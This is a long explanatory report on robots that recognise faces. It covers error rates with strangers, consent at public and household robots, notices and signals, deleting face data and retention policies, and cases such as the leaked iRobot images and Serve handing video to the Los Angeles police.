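where $D$ is the share of enrolled people identified and $F$ is the share of strangers mistaken for someone enrolled. With $\alpha=0.9$, the coffee bar's combined method had a loss of 0.30 and face recognition alone had 0.48, so the combined method was better.

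A hotel lobby may have nine strangers for every enrolled guest. With $\alpha=0.1$, the same results give a loss of 0.73 for the combined method and 0.31 for face recognition alone, which reverses the ranking. A method that works well for a clinic's regular patients can therefore be a bad choice for a robot in a public place.

Other robot tests leave out strangers. *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions* reports an average accuracy of 89% for six people whose appearance or surroundings had changed. But its software always picks one of the people it has learned, so the test can't measure how often the software would mistake a stranger for one of them. PAL Robotics warns of misclassification but gives no error rate.

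### LOVOT's 99.7%

The best-known accuracy figure for a household robot is 99.7%, for GROOVE X's LOVOT. Biometric Update's *Love robot will make you feel seen with CyberLink facial recognition* attributes it to GROOVE X. In the companies' joint announcement, CyberLink credits the figure to its FaceMe software, and Macnica, their technology partner, also presents it as a general feature of that software. The figure is a maker's claim about a component and does not come from a trial of LOVOT with people at home.

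The 99.7% figure probably comes from NIST's one-to-one tests. In 2020, CyberLink reported that FaceMe was 99.70% accurate on visa photographs and 97.17% accurate on unposed ones, both at a false match rate of one in 10,000. If so, 99.7% is how often the software accepted two photographs of the same person as a match. It doesn't measure how often the software would accept a stranger. At that false match rate, a robot with 200 people in its gallery would greet about 20 of 1,000 strangers by the wrong name, as in the hotel example.

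LOVOT normally has a much smaller gallery. With four people enrolled, the formula predicts that it would mistake about one in 2,500 unrelated visitors for a family member. But the people it has to tell apart are often related, and Apple warns that false matches are more likely with twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

The figure also doesn't account for the angle and distortion of LOVOT's camera images. CyberLink notes that the robot is only 43 cm tall, so it often looks up at faces, and that its wide-angle camera can distort them. If an adult whose face is 160 cm above the floor stands a metre away and looks straight ahead, LOVOT sees the face from nearly 50 degrees below. CyberLink says its software corrects for such angles and distortion, but a test on visa photographs doesn't measure how well it does so.

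### What happens after a mistake

The barista robot in Paris treated its identification of a customer as correct unless the customer objected. Some customers didn't notice when it was wrong, and the robot misheard others, so it failed to enrol some newcomers. Recommending someone else's favourite coffee does little harm, but a clinic robot that worked the same way could read out another patient's heart problems.

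The tablet confirmation at the Bogotá clinic guarded against this, but it brought the average recognition time to 24.8 seconds. The barista robot, which did not ask for confirmation, took 3.1 seconds. Confirmation also works only if people answer honestly, and a robot that asks "Are you Ana?" has already told a stranger that Ana uses it. Someone who wants Ana's private information might hold up her photograph to cause a false match. Grother notes that pictures of faces are easy to find on social media, so a robot that gives out personal information should check that it is looking at a live person.

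A false match can also corrupt a record. If a robot adds new templates after each recognition, as Huang and Xiang's system does, it may store a stranger's face under Ana's name and then mistake that stranger for her more often.

False alerts are a particular problem when a robot looks for people on a watch list. Grother imagines a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag about five visitors a day. If one real cheat turned up each week, staff would get 35 false alerts for every correct one. Real systems can do worse. The US Federal Trade Commission examined the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition and reported thousands of false matches.

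Missed matches are a problem for household patrol robots. If Amazon's Astro is watching for unfamiliar people, it could fail to recognize a resident and treat them as an intruder. Raising the threshold for a match would make these false alerts more common.

Errors that fall repeatedly on one group do more harm than the average error rate suggests. If a robot repeatedly fails to recognise the same resident, she has to give her name every day while it greets her neighbours. False matches affect enrolled people as well as strangers. If the software often confuses older Nigerian women with one another, an enrolled woman from that group faces a higher risk that the robot will reveal her information to someone it mistakes for her.

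Irfan and colleagues found that face recognition was more accurate for some people than for others in a set of 200. Their combined method reduced the gap by estimating people's age and gender, which some roboticists think robots shouldn't do, but it also mistook more strangers for enrolled users. Grother recommends that operators record which people the software confuses with each other, raise the match threshold if necessary and avoid algorithms with large differences between groups. He adds that people may be better than software at recognising those they know well and at telling siblings apart. Before a care-home robot hands over medicine, a check by a carer who knows the residents may therefore be a better safeguard than a stricter threshold.

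## Whether people near a robot can give real consent

A hotel guest's agreement to let a robot learn her face means little unless she knows that the robot will store a template of her face and may sometimes mistake somebody else for her. She also needs a free choice, so she should still get the service if she refuses. She has to agree through a clear act, such as pressing a button, because people stand near robots for many reasons. And she needs a way to change her mind later. Laws on face data turn these conditions into legal tests, which differ from place to place.

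Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, borrow some finer distinctions from the law on intentional harms and apply them to robots. In a hotel lobby, they might work like this:

- **Actual consent** is a state of mind. The guest is willing to let the robot scan her face, whether she says so or shows it by what she does.
- **Apparent consent** means that she isn't willing, but the operator reasonably believes she is, perhaps because she walked up and smiled at the camera.
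- **Presumed consent** means that nobody asked her, but the operator reasonably believes she would have said yes. The standard example is pushing a child out of the way of a car.
- **Reluctant consent** means that she goes along with something she would rather avoid. Sarathy and colleagues compare this to a taxi passenger who says nothing about an upsetting route.

They also describe constructive consent, which applies even when someone objects, as when a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident. Greeting hotel guests by name would be hard to justify on that basis.

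### A robot that offered an alternative

The best evidence on enrolment at a public robot comes from the University of Technology Sydney. For *Privacy First* (2019), Tonkin, Vitale and colleagues put a Pepper robot next to the reception desk of a government-managed startup centre for seven working days. They used a banner behind the robot to tell visitors about the study.

When the robot detected a face about 1.2 metres away, it greeted the person and introduced the study. If the person stayed, a researcher came over with an information sheet. The robot then showed a consent form on its tablet, asked for a name, and explained how its face recognition worked and what would happen to the data. It also offered visitors the option of showing it a QR code on a phone instead. Anyone who chose face recognition had to stand still and look into the camera in the robot's forehead. Everyone then had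 to finish registering on a website.

Of the 103 people in the results, 78 chose face recognition, 18 chose the QR code and 7 left after hearing about face recognition. The researchers estimate that, without the QR code, as many as 25 might have left. The number would be lower if some of the 18 had given in and registered their faces.

The process was careful, but the robot's software compared visitors' faces with those on record during the greeting, before they saw the consent form. The 103 also exclude anyone who walked off during the greeting or rejected the form, so probably fewer than 76% of all the people the robot greeted would accept face recognition.

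Users clearly agreed to register, since they had to press a button and pose for the camera. Withdrawing was harder. Users could delete their profiles on the website, but 34 of the 78 people who gave the robot a face template never finished setting up the online account they needed to do this. The researchers had promised to delete the data after the study, but a hotel's robot may have no such end date.

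The choice was unusually free because people lost little by refusing. The robot could tell jokes and pose for selfies, but the more useful services the researchers had planned weren't ready. Someone who has to use a robot to check in or find a hospital ward has more to lose by refusing.

### Ways to enrol

Robots can also enrol people through conversation alone, or let one person enrol others.

| Method | What it does well | How consent can fail |
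| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | It is quick and needs no reading | The robot may mishear a refusal, and other people can hear the answer |
| Touchscreen | The button press is clear, and the screen can show full details | People may skip the text or be unable to read or reach it |
| Phone app or website | People can read at leisure and change their settings later | Some people have no suitable phone, and others never finish |
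| Household owner enrols others | It spares people who struggle with devices | The owner may not ask them |

Asking for consent by voice is risky in a noisy lobby, where DEVI, the Sri Lankan receptionist robot, struggled with spoken queries. If a robot mistakes "no" for "yes", it will store the face of someone who has just refused. Designers can reduce this risk by treating any unclear answer as a refusal and showing the recorded answer on a screen.

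Asking for consent aloud also puts people under social pressure. In a household study described below, almost everyone said "please" and "thank you" when giving the robot examples of requests, mostly without noticing. Some people may find it hard to refuse a friendly robot, especially with a queue behind them.

A touchscreen avoids mishearing, but full explanations take time. Registering with the Sydney robot took up to five minutes, partly because the researchers wanted everyone to receive the same information. Slowness was the most common complaint, and three people disliked having to bend down to type. A hotel would be tempted to shorten the explanation or put it behind a "more information" button, which most guests probably wouldn't press.

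Phone apps are better suited to changing settings and withdrawing consent. Lavi, Turgeman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Co-designed Data Management Application for Care Robots Privacy and Usability Perspectives* that existing interfaces often have a fixed structure that doesn't allow for personal preferences. In Sydney, the website was also a poor place to start, since only three people began there and none of them went on to visit the robot.

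Enrolment by a household owner gives the weakest evidence of consent, because the owner reads the terms and presses the button, but the face may belong to a partner, a lodger or a cleaner. A robot like Sony's aibo learns faces by itself, so even the owner may not notice when it starts to recognise somebody new.

### Willing users and resigned ones

For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 American adults who owned smart home devices and had used AI chatbots. The researchers showed them the specifications of a household robot with visual and voice recognition, based on five robots on the market. To make the robot seem real, they said they were helping a company develop it, and explained the deception afterwards. They didn't mention privacy or security until the last part of the interview.

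Most participants had few worries about buying such a robot for themselves. Some were uncomfortable with data collection but considered it inevitable. One called it "terrifying" how much technology companies knew, but also "part of the social contract that we have with all these companies". This resembles the reluctant consent that Sarathy and colleagues describe. An operator couldn't tell from its records whether someone had agreed reluctantly or enthusiastically, because both are recorded as the same button press.

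Other participants lacked the knowledge to judge the risks. About half had never heard the term "social robot", and one participant said that, without having tried a robot, she "wouldn't even know where to begin" with possible concerns. Another trusted US health privacy law to protect data from a robot used for medical purposes, although the law wouldn't normally cover a robot that a family bought for itself.

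*It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whole households, with 36 people aged 3 to 67 from 15 homes. In a laboratory furnished like a living room, the participants met Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen, which a researcher controlled remotely. They discussed scenarios such as a robot overhearing plans for a surprise party, then designed features to protect their privacy.

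All the households wanted control over when the robot collected data and what it kept. Almost all wanted physical controls such as an off switch, a lens cover or removable storage. Many suggested separate profiles so that users couldn't see each other's information, and most proposed that the robot tell users apart by face, voice or other biometric data. Some participants became more willing to let the robot recognise them when they realised this could keep their information from the rest of the family.

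But participants weren't sure they would use these controls. One said that repeatedly telling a robot what not to collect would be "a little too much". Another didn't want to manage the data and thought that anyone who bought such a robot would have to accept the risks. Attachment to the robot could also discourage people from using the controls. One person expected to feel bad about switching the robot off, and another said they would be sad if it couldn't remember small things.

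These answers suggest that a way to withdraw consent isn't enough if using it is tedious or feels unkind. A robot that collects little data until someone turns more features on would protect people who never open the settings.

### What people say and what they do

Interviews like these can reveal problems that designers haven't thought of, but samples of 19 and 36 people are too small to show how common a view is. Most participants in the household study were white and well educated, and they met the robot only once. They expected their views to change after living with a robot. One household thought they would get so used to it that they would stop noticing when it captured private information.

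How researchers gather people's views also affects how much concern about privacy they find. Nearly all the participants in the study by Bell and colleagues raised privacy concerns before the interviewer did. But the study also cites an analysis of YouTube and Bilibili reviews of home robots, in which only 7% of comments were about privacy. People who have just gone through a list of a robot's sensors are likely to think harder about them than people watching a product review.

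Before the Sydney project's trial, 274 people online watched a video of the registration process and said which method they would choose. About 74% picked face recognition, compared with 81% of the people who later registered at the robot. For this simple and specific choice, the online answers were a fairly good guide to what other people did.

General attitudes to privacy were a worse guide to what people chose. Of the 31 people who completed the survey after registering, 19 placed themselves in the two most private of five categories. Only three of the 31 had chosen the QR code, so at least 16 of those 19 had registered their faces.

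Tonkin and colleagues interpret this result through contextual integrity, the theory that people judge the use of information by the norms of the setting. On this view, participants found it appropriate to let this robot recognise their faces in this place. Convenience may explain the result just as well, since it was by far the most common reason people gave for choosing face recognition. The researchers also caution that participants may have trusted a public university more than they would a company. A shop with the same enrolment rate therefore couldn't conclude that its customers didn't care about privacy.

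### People who never meant to use the robot

In Sydney, about a quarter of the people who had already stopped, talked to the robot and accepted the consent form didn't choose face recognition. An operator therefore has no good reason to presume that a particular stranger walking past would agree to a scan if asked. A passer-by who doesn't know that the robot recognises faces hasn't given actual consent either.

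Agreeing to one use of a camera also doesn't mean agreeing to others. *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) reports that the scoping review *Bystander Privacy Implications of Robots in Everyday Spaces* (Dietrich, Sarkisian and Weisswange, 2026) distinguishes between sensing, interpretation and sharing. Someone in a corridor may be happy for a delivery robot to sense her so that it doesn't run into her, but not for it to work out who she is, which is interpretation, or to tell a guard or a shop that she was there, which is sharing.

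Many people don't notice robots. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot in a city, most passers-by didn't notice the robot for much of the trial. Adding an animated flag pole didn't significantly increase attention. A sound did, but it didn't persuade many more people to engage with the robot. These cues signalled that the robot was uncertain, not that it was recording, but a privacy notice would face the same problem.

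*NarraGuide* (2025) describes a museum robot that carried a sign saying it was recording for research. Most bystanders who noticed the robot walked away without interacting with it. Some may have been refusing to take part rather than just uninterested, but either way, the robot had probably filmed them by the time they could read the sign. People exploring the museum remotely through the robot's camera could see the bystanders, and one participant was "more interested in people than geology".

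Blind and partially sighted people may get no warning about a robot's sensors. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) calls for accessible ways to tell them, and notes a lack of research into what they need as bystanders.

At home, the bystanders are often guests or workers. *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions devices that people use to monitor domestic workers and visitors at the door. A cleaner who objects to a robot may risk losing her job, so her silence is poor evidence that she chose freely. A flatmate can complain more easily, but the robot may belong to someone who refuses to get rid of it. *Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 761 people in the United States about smart homes and points out that bystanders' preferences vary and may differ from those of the main users.

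About half the households that Li and colleagues studied wanted to restrict guests' interactions with the robot. One couple said they would tell visitors what the robot could do and let the visitors decide whether to bring it out. Several households proposed a guest mode, and some suggested that the robot could use face or voice recognition to tell guests from residents. With face recognition, however, the robot would have to analyse guests' faces before it could identify them as guests. A resident could avoid this by switching on guest mode manually before opening the door.

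Nilgar and colleagues' own experiment had a similar problem. Forty participants took a Japanese lesson from a robot that made rude remarks about their pronunciation and handwriting while another person sat nearby. For half of them, the robot looked around for the other person, turned away and showed the remarks silently on its screen. These participants rated its awareness of privacy at 5.84 out of 7, compared with 3.36 among those who heard the remarks aloud. But the software had to compare numerical descriptions of people's faces and bodies to tell the learner from the bystander. It processed the images locally and cleared the learner's profile afterwards. In a public place, a robot that protected its user this way would be analysing people who hadn't agreed to it.

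### Children and people with dementia

Consent is harder when the person can't fully understand the request. Parents usually decide for young children, but a parent's interests can conflict with the child's. In one household, a mother suggested sending the robot to check on her children in their rooms. Her 11-year-old daughter said she would tell it to turn off. The mother then wondered which of them should have the final say.

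Six of the eight households with children discussed parental controls. Parents of younger children preferred to disable some features, while parents of older children wanted the robot to ask permission for sensitive tasks. Parents expected these rules to change as the children grew up. In interviews by Bell and colleagues, one parent wanted an "authorization request" before a robot used any image of his child. Bell and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Levinson and colleagues, in which six families debated whether robots should do various privacy-sensitive tasks. Parents and children reached different decisions for different uses, so one approval at setup would be a poor substitute for asking about each use.

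In the household study, adults gave written consent and children gave verbal assent, meaning they also agreed in their own words. A robot could likewise require a parent's permission but still not enrol a child who says no. Very young children can't give even verbal assent, so the safest course is not to enrol them unless there is a good reason for the robot to recognise them.

Unlike children, adults with dementia have a lifetime of preferences to consider, and their abilities may vary from day to day. A care home resident might agree to face recognition on Monday and have forgotten by Thursday. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) warns that consent in care is rarely a one-time event, because residents' cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives visit. It recommends cautious default settings and simple ways to pause a robot's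 sensors.

Someone who decides on a resident's behalf has to ask what she would have wanted, so this is a form of presumed consent. Relatives may be too quick to assume she would agree. Most of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed were comfortable buying a robot for an elderly family member, and one liked the idea of a "watchdog" for his mother. Nearly all the interviewees were under 65, and the researchers caution that older people might feel differently.

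Older people and those who care for them express different priorities. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents, caregivers, therapists and others discussed what robots should do in care homes. The participants put privacy ahead of personalised conversation, partly because they feared data breaches and didn't trust the robot's abilities. One therapist did not want the robot to have any health information. Residents were generally willing to let a robot into their rooms but disagreed about how it should respect their privacy there. If residents come to think of the robot as a companion, a care home may need to remind them regularly that it has a camera.

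A single signature on admission is weak evidence that a resident still agrees months later. Staff could ask her again at intervals, in simple words and with the robot present. If she turns away or becomes upset when it approaches, they could treat that as a refusal, even if her relatives have signed a consent form.

### Whom privacy policies address

Companies usually inform people through a privacy policy, and the few reviews of robot makers' policies are not encouraging. Chatzimichali and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, analysed eight robot companies' terms and found that the companies communicated their policies inconsistently. *Your Robot Might Be Inadvertently or Deliberately Spying on You* (Eleshin, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) also examines the industry's privacy practices and warns that robots make direct surveillance easier.

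Even a well-written policy may not inform its readers. A participant in the household study described facing a 19-page privacy policy and doubted that people who read all of it would understand the jargon.

These documents are also written mainly for the buyer. Help Net Security's *Connected homes* reports on research at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics into the policies of 20 major makers of smart cameras and doorbells. Most of the companies left protecting bystanders to the device's owner. A robot's maker could shift responsibility in the same way, and a visitor would then get no information unless the owner passed it on.

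Most of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed wanted privacy information on the robot's packaging or online. Packaging can help someone choosing a robot for the home, but hotel guests won't see it. The hotel operator needs to put the essential facts where guests will meet the robot: whether it recognises faces, where it stores them and how guests can refuse.

### Signs, lights and spoken warnings

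A sign at the entrance to a lobby works better than one on the robot, because people can read it before they come into the camera's view. But a sign gives people a choice only if they can take another route or use another desk, and walking past it is not a clear act of agreement. Signs also don't help people who can't see them, can't read the language or are looking at their phones.

Lights can show what a robot is doing at any moment. LOVOT, aibo and Astro all have visual signals for some uses of their cameras. But a "camera on" light would be lit almost constantly on a robot that steers by camera, and it wouldn't show whether the robot was recognising faces. A separate light for face recognition would be more informative if people knew what it meant and the software couldn't bypass it.

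Some households in the study by Li and colleagues also wanted a signal that the robot was not recording, such as a sleeping face. Participants disagreed about how noticeable the signals should be. Some hated interruptions, while one liked the robot's face because it reminded her that the robot might be listening.

Movement is a less reliable signal. In Nilgar and colleagues' experiment, all 20 people with the adaptive robot said it had looked around, but only 12 thought it had noticed the other person. Six people in the other group also said the robot had looked around, although it hadn't scanned the room. A robot that turns its camera away may reassure people, but they can't tell from this whether it has stopped recording.

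Spoken warnings can reach people who don't see the robot, including blind people. The warning has to start early enough to be useful. If a robot begins analysing faces at a distance $r$ and a person approaches it at speed $v$, a warning that lasts $t$ seconds must start when the person is at least

$$d=r+vt$$

away. With the Sydney robot's range of 1.2 metres, a normal walking speed of 1.3 metres per second and a five-second warning, $d$ is 7.7 metres. If the robot is also driving towards the person at 0.7 metres per second, it rises to 11.2 metres. Even then, the person has no time to think or turn round. In a busy station, the robot would be talking constantly, and most people would soon ignore it.

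A physical cover over the lens is easier to trust, because people can see that it works and no software update can open it. Some participants in the household study didn't believe that their smart speakers had stopped listening until they unplugged them. But a cover doesn't block the microphone, and a robot that steers by camera may have to stop moving with its lens covered. A cover also mostly helps residents, since a hotel guest can hardly walk up to a robot and cover its lens.

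### Asking before computing a template

Offering an equal service without face recognition does more to give people a free choice than any notice. The QR code in Sydney gave access to the same functions, and two of the three users who explained their choice said they didn't trust the system or its operator with their faces. The alternative wasn't fully equivalent, because users had to take out a phone and give an email address, and the robot couldn't greet them unprompted. A hotel could add a printed card for guests without phones and keep the front desk open for those who want to avoid the robot.

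The robot should also offer this choice before it tries to identify anyone. The Sydney robot could have greeted the visitor using face detection alone, then shown buttons for face recognition, a QR code and use without an account. It would have compared the visitor's face with the gallery only if they pressed the face recognition button. If the visitor said nothing or walked away, the software would not have computed a template.

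Limiting identification to people who press a button to consent takes little new technology. An operator using PAL Robotics' software, for example, would have to change the default settings, keep the identification program off until someone pressed the button, and then pass it only the face directly in front of the screen. If the program received every face in view, one visitor's consent would let the robot scan everybody in the queue behind her.

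Enrolled guests who still wanted unprompted greetings could carry a badge that triggered face recognition, but the robot might also capture other people's faces unless it waited until the guest was alone in front of the camera.

Withdrawing consent needs the same care. If a guest presses "forget me", the robot has to find her template, most obviously by scanning her face again. A guest who objects to another scan should be able to use a code from her enrolment receipt or ask at the desk. Staff would then need a record of which template is hers. If the robot enrolled strangers under random numbers, it may have no way to find their templates without scanning them again.

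## How long face data is kept and what else it is used for

When a guest presses "forget me", the robot may delete her face template but leave her face in photographs, videos and backups. How hard these are to delete depends on what the operator has done with them.

### What deleting a face involves

The robot holds a stranger's template in working memory while the software compares it with the gallery. If no program saves the template, the robot overwrites it within a second or so. The operator still has to check that nothing else records it. A crash report, for example, can copy whatever was in memory when a program failed.

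To delete a person's enrolled template, the operator removes every row stored under their ID. A system like Huang and Xiang's may store 31 rows per person. With the ROS package that PAL's robots use, the operator should stop the program before deleting the rows and any enrolment photographs. The program rewrites its file of known faces when it shuts down, so anyone deleted from the file before then will probably reappear. The neural network needs no changes, because it was not trained on that person's pictures.

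The hard part of deleting a video clip may be finding it. If a woman asks a delivery company to erase its footage of her, she has to say where and when the robot passed her. Otherwise the company could search its video for her face, but it would have to compute a face template, which it may never have had. Overwriting all video after a fixed period avoids this search.

Restoring a backup can bring back face data that has been deleted. Suppose a hotel deletes Ana's face template on 1 March 2027 and keeps each nightly backup for 90 days. The last backup containing her template dates from 28 February and expires on 29 May. If the robot breaks down in April and staff restore the February backup, the robot will recognise Ana again. The hotel can prevent this by keeping a list of deleted ID numbers and deleting the matching templates again after every restoration.

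Training is much harder to undo. A developer who deletes Ana's picture from a training set keeps it out of future models, but models already trained on it don't change. During training, the software adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, a little for each picture or batch of pictures:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta\,\nabla\ell(x,w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the picture and $\ell$ for the model's error on it. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so Ana's picture affects every later step.

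Subtracting the change a picture made to a model during training doesn't always remove the picture's influence. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each picture has a value and moves the weight halfway towards it. Ana's picture, with a value of 8, moves the weight to 4. The next picture has a value of 4, so the weight stays there. Without Ana's picture, the weight would have ended at 2, but subtracting her step of 4 from the final weight gives 0.

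The surest way to remove her picture's influence is to retrain the model without it, which takes a lot of computing for a large model. Developers can reduce the computing needed by dividing the pictures among several smaller models and retraining only the one that used hers, though this may make the system less accurate. Other methods adjust the finished model, but it is hard to prove that they have removed all of a picture's influence.

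That influence may be harmless. A model trained on millions of street scenes to avoid pedestrians normally can't identify Ana or draw her face. Models that generate pictures or video pose a greater risk because they sometimes reproduce training examples.

### Retention periods in privacy policies

Companies that run robots in public mostly describe how long they keep video, not face templates. Knightscope's undated *Privacy Policy* sets limits for its security robots. Starship's *What can we help you with?* describes the cameras on its delivery robots, and Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* covers a four-legged robot that companies use for inspections. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots on city pavements, updated its *Privacy Notice* in October 2026. 1X, which makes the household humanoid NEO, last updated its *Privacy Policy* in October 2025.

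| Company | Data | Stated period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knightscope | Raw video on the robot | At most 30 days |
| | Clips linked to alerts | The life of the customer's contract |
| | Logs with customer metadata | At least one year |
| Starship | High-resolution images taken while the robot drives itself | Generally "a very short duration" |
| Boston Dynamics | Service logs | Six months after upload, or longer if still needed |
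| | Data in its Orbit cloud service | Until 10 days after the account closes, at most |
| Serve Robotics | Video and audio from robots | None given |
| 1X | Personal information in general | None given |

Knightscope's retention limits are the most specific, but they may be out of date. Its newer policy, effective July 2026, covers only visitors to its website and gives no retention period for robot video.

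Serve bases its retention periods on factors such as the need to defend claims, legal requirements and its contracts with delivery partners. An injured pedestrian may have years to sue, so the need to defend claims could justify keeping video for a long time. In its privacy notice, Serve also excludes information collected in public spaces from the state privacy rights it describes, such as deletion. But the notice also mentions extra identity checks for requests about data from its robots, so a passer-by can't easily tell whether Serve would delete video of her.

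Eleshin and colleagues examined 20 US robot companies and found no privacy policy on three of their websites. They report that 80% did not tell users they could ask for their data to be deleted, and that 75% shared data with third parties. Eleven of the 20 made only industrial robots, so the figures are at best a rough guide to robots that interact with the public.

### When a robot changes hands or its maker closes

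Sony's robot dog aibo can remember up to 100 faces, according to Cowan, so a second-hand one may recognise its former owner's family and friends. The owner can erase the dog's data by choosing "Initialize aibo" in the phone app. Sony accepts no liability if someone else views data left on the dog. Erasing a robot may leave copies of its data in the cloud, which the owner has to delete separately.

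Rental companies move robots between customers. If nobody resets a robot between jobs, it could greet a former clinic patient by name in a shopping centre. The end of a contract can trigger deletion in the cloud, as with Boston Dynamics' 10-day limit. Knightscope keeps alert clips for the length of the contract, so a shopper who sets off an alert in the first week of a three-year contract could stay on file for nearly three years, and perhaps longer if the customer renews.

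If a robot maker fails, creditors may be able to sell its data. Serve, 1X and Knightscope all reserve the right to transfer personal information in a bankruptcy. In its July policy, Knightscope promises to notify the people affected first. It can do this for website visitors who left an email address, but not for passers-by it has never identified.

A company that acquires a robot maker may also want the data for a different purpose. Eleshin and colleagues describe a scenario in which parents buy a learning robot for a disabled child and stop using it after three years. A larger corporation later acquires the maker and uses the child's records to develop new products, without telling the family.

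Templates stored on the robot wouldn't pass to the maker's creditors, but they could become harder to erase. If the maker's app stopped working, an aibo owner would lose the usual way to reset the robot. A LOVOT that stops moving after too long offline still holds its data. The owner might have to remove or destroy the drive.

### Household pictures that reached social media

The best-known leak of pictures from household robots came from vacuum cleaners. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, had employees and paid testers run development models in their homes. It shared the pictures these robots took with companies such as Scale AI, whose contractors labelled the objects in them to train the vacuum's software. In 2022, MIT Technology Review revealed that workers in Venezuela had posted at least 15 pictures from a 2020 project to social media groups.

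Some faces were clearly visible. Techdirt quotes the original report's description of a young woman on the toilet and a boy who looked eight or nine. The workers were there to label objects, not to identify people, and the reports don't mention face recognition, but anyone who knew the boy could have recognised him.

iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, replied that the company needed such pictures to train its software and that they came from people who had signed consent agreements. Nearly a dozen testers later contacted the magazine to complain, as described in MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). Several shared an agreement of about 1,300 words. It allowed iRobot to use images for machine learning but never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at them. iRobot said that tests involving labelled pictures had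 additional terms.

One tester who worked in IT thought iRobot had explained the recording well, partly because the vacuum had a sticker about it, but he objected to a system that let a contractor export the pictures. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a US privacy group, pointed out that a single tester had to consent for everyone in the home.

iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI after the magazine asked about the pictures, but it had no way to delete the workers' screenshots. It said it had notified the people in the 15 pictures. It did not answer when asked whether it would notify other participants.

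### Police requests for delivery-robot video

In February 2023, two men tried to steal a Serve robot in Hollywood. Emails obtained for 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* (2023) show that a Serve employee sent the robot's video to the Los Angeles police in March without waiting for a subpoena. The company supplied footage again in July, this time under subpoena, and the men were convicted.

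The police replied that robot companies provided video only when the companies were victims of a crime, according to Quintana (2023) in *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted "Bot-Napping"*. In its notice, Serve now promises to release robot recordings only in response to valid legal process, and to try to notify the people affected where the law allows. But the notice also permits sharing to protect the company's property, so it isn't clear whether an employee could again volunteer video of a theft.

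The suspects were visible in the video. A detective on the case told 404 Media that without it there was "no way of identifying the perpetrators", although Serve said officers arrested the suspects after arriving at the scene. 404 Media's article doesn't mention face recognition, but police could run it on such video themselves.

How long a company keeps footage limits what the police can get. Serve said the police had asked for the video before it was deleted, and that the company routinely deleted camera footage unless there were compelling safety or security concerns. It didn't say how soon it deleted the footage.

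### Remote operators

Many robots that seem autonomous sometimes have people watching through their cameras. Starship gives its remote assistants a low-resolution picture, further obscured to hide people's identities. According to Serve's notice for Australia, its robots record continuously while operating but don't use face recognition. The company expects to share personal information with recipients in Mexico, the Philippines and Colombia, whose work includes remote operation. The notice doesn't mention blurring faces for these recipients.

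*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that the NEO robot was due to reach American homes at the end of 2026, initially controlled by operators. An operator could see the same family every day and learn to recognise them without any software.

1X has promised to limit what operators can see and do. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, owners can choose when operators may take control and which rooms they may not enter. The company also promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video. If it blurs only those people, the robot must distinguish them from others, which may require face recognition. Blurring every face would require only face detection and would also protect visitors who were never asked.

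### Video used to train robots

Operators' sessions also produce training data. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told journalists, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product." The Jerusalem Post reported that people who ordered NEO early would have to agree to operators looking into their homes so that 1X could collect this data. But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company as saying that owners can always opt out of helping to improve NEO, and that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build profiles of them.

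Early buyers accepted 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), which apply the company's website privacy policy. That policy describes contact details, payments and cookies but not video from a robot, so the documents don't specify how long 1X keeps such video or how else it is used.

Serve lists training AI models among the uses of its robots' data. In Australia it specifies navigation, mapping and safety systems, for which faces would be visible but not identified. (In Chicago, two customers allege in lawsuits that Serve's and Coco Robotics' robots scanned their faces without consent, which both companies dispute.)

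Companion robots could collect far more data. In *Beyond Tasks*, Menik and Jayalath (2026) propose robotic pets that learn continuously from living with people. Such a pet could keep gathering data as it explores and plays all day, whereas an industrial robot may stand idle between jobs. Its owner would correct it through praise or scolding. For Menik and Jayalath, how long such a robot should keep information is an open research question. The pet may adapt better the longer it remembers a household, so a short retention period would be a greater drawback for it than for a robot that delivers food.

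### Is there a good reason to keep it?

Safety investigations are the best reason to keep video. If a delivery robot knocks someone over, a recording can show what happened, and it may help the pedestrian as much as the company. The company only needs video of the accident, so it can overwrite ordinary video quickly and save a clip when the robot detects a collision or somebody reports one. It should still keep ordinary video long enough for an injured person to complain, which may take several days.

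The effect of a shorter period is easy to estimate. If a robot films $n$ people a day and keeps its video for $T$ days, then at any time it holds about

$$nT$$

appearances. For a security robot that films 1,000 people a day, that means 30,000 appearances with a 30-day limit and 7,000 with a seven-day limit. Saved clips need their own limit. Five alerts a day with two people in each would add 10,950 appearances over a three-year contract, more than the seven days of ordinary video. Deleting false alarms promptly would remove many of them.

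Better navigation is a weaker reason to keep identifiable faces. A robot has to learn where people are and how they move, and blurring faces preserves most of that information. Starship's obscured video suggests that a person can guide a robot without identifying the people nearby, though training a model may require more detail. Blurring can hide where someone is looking, and a robot might need that information to judge whether a pedestrian has noticed it. Developers could collect gaze data from volunteers instead.

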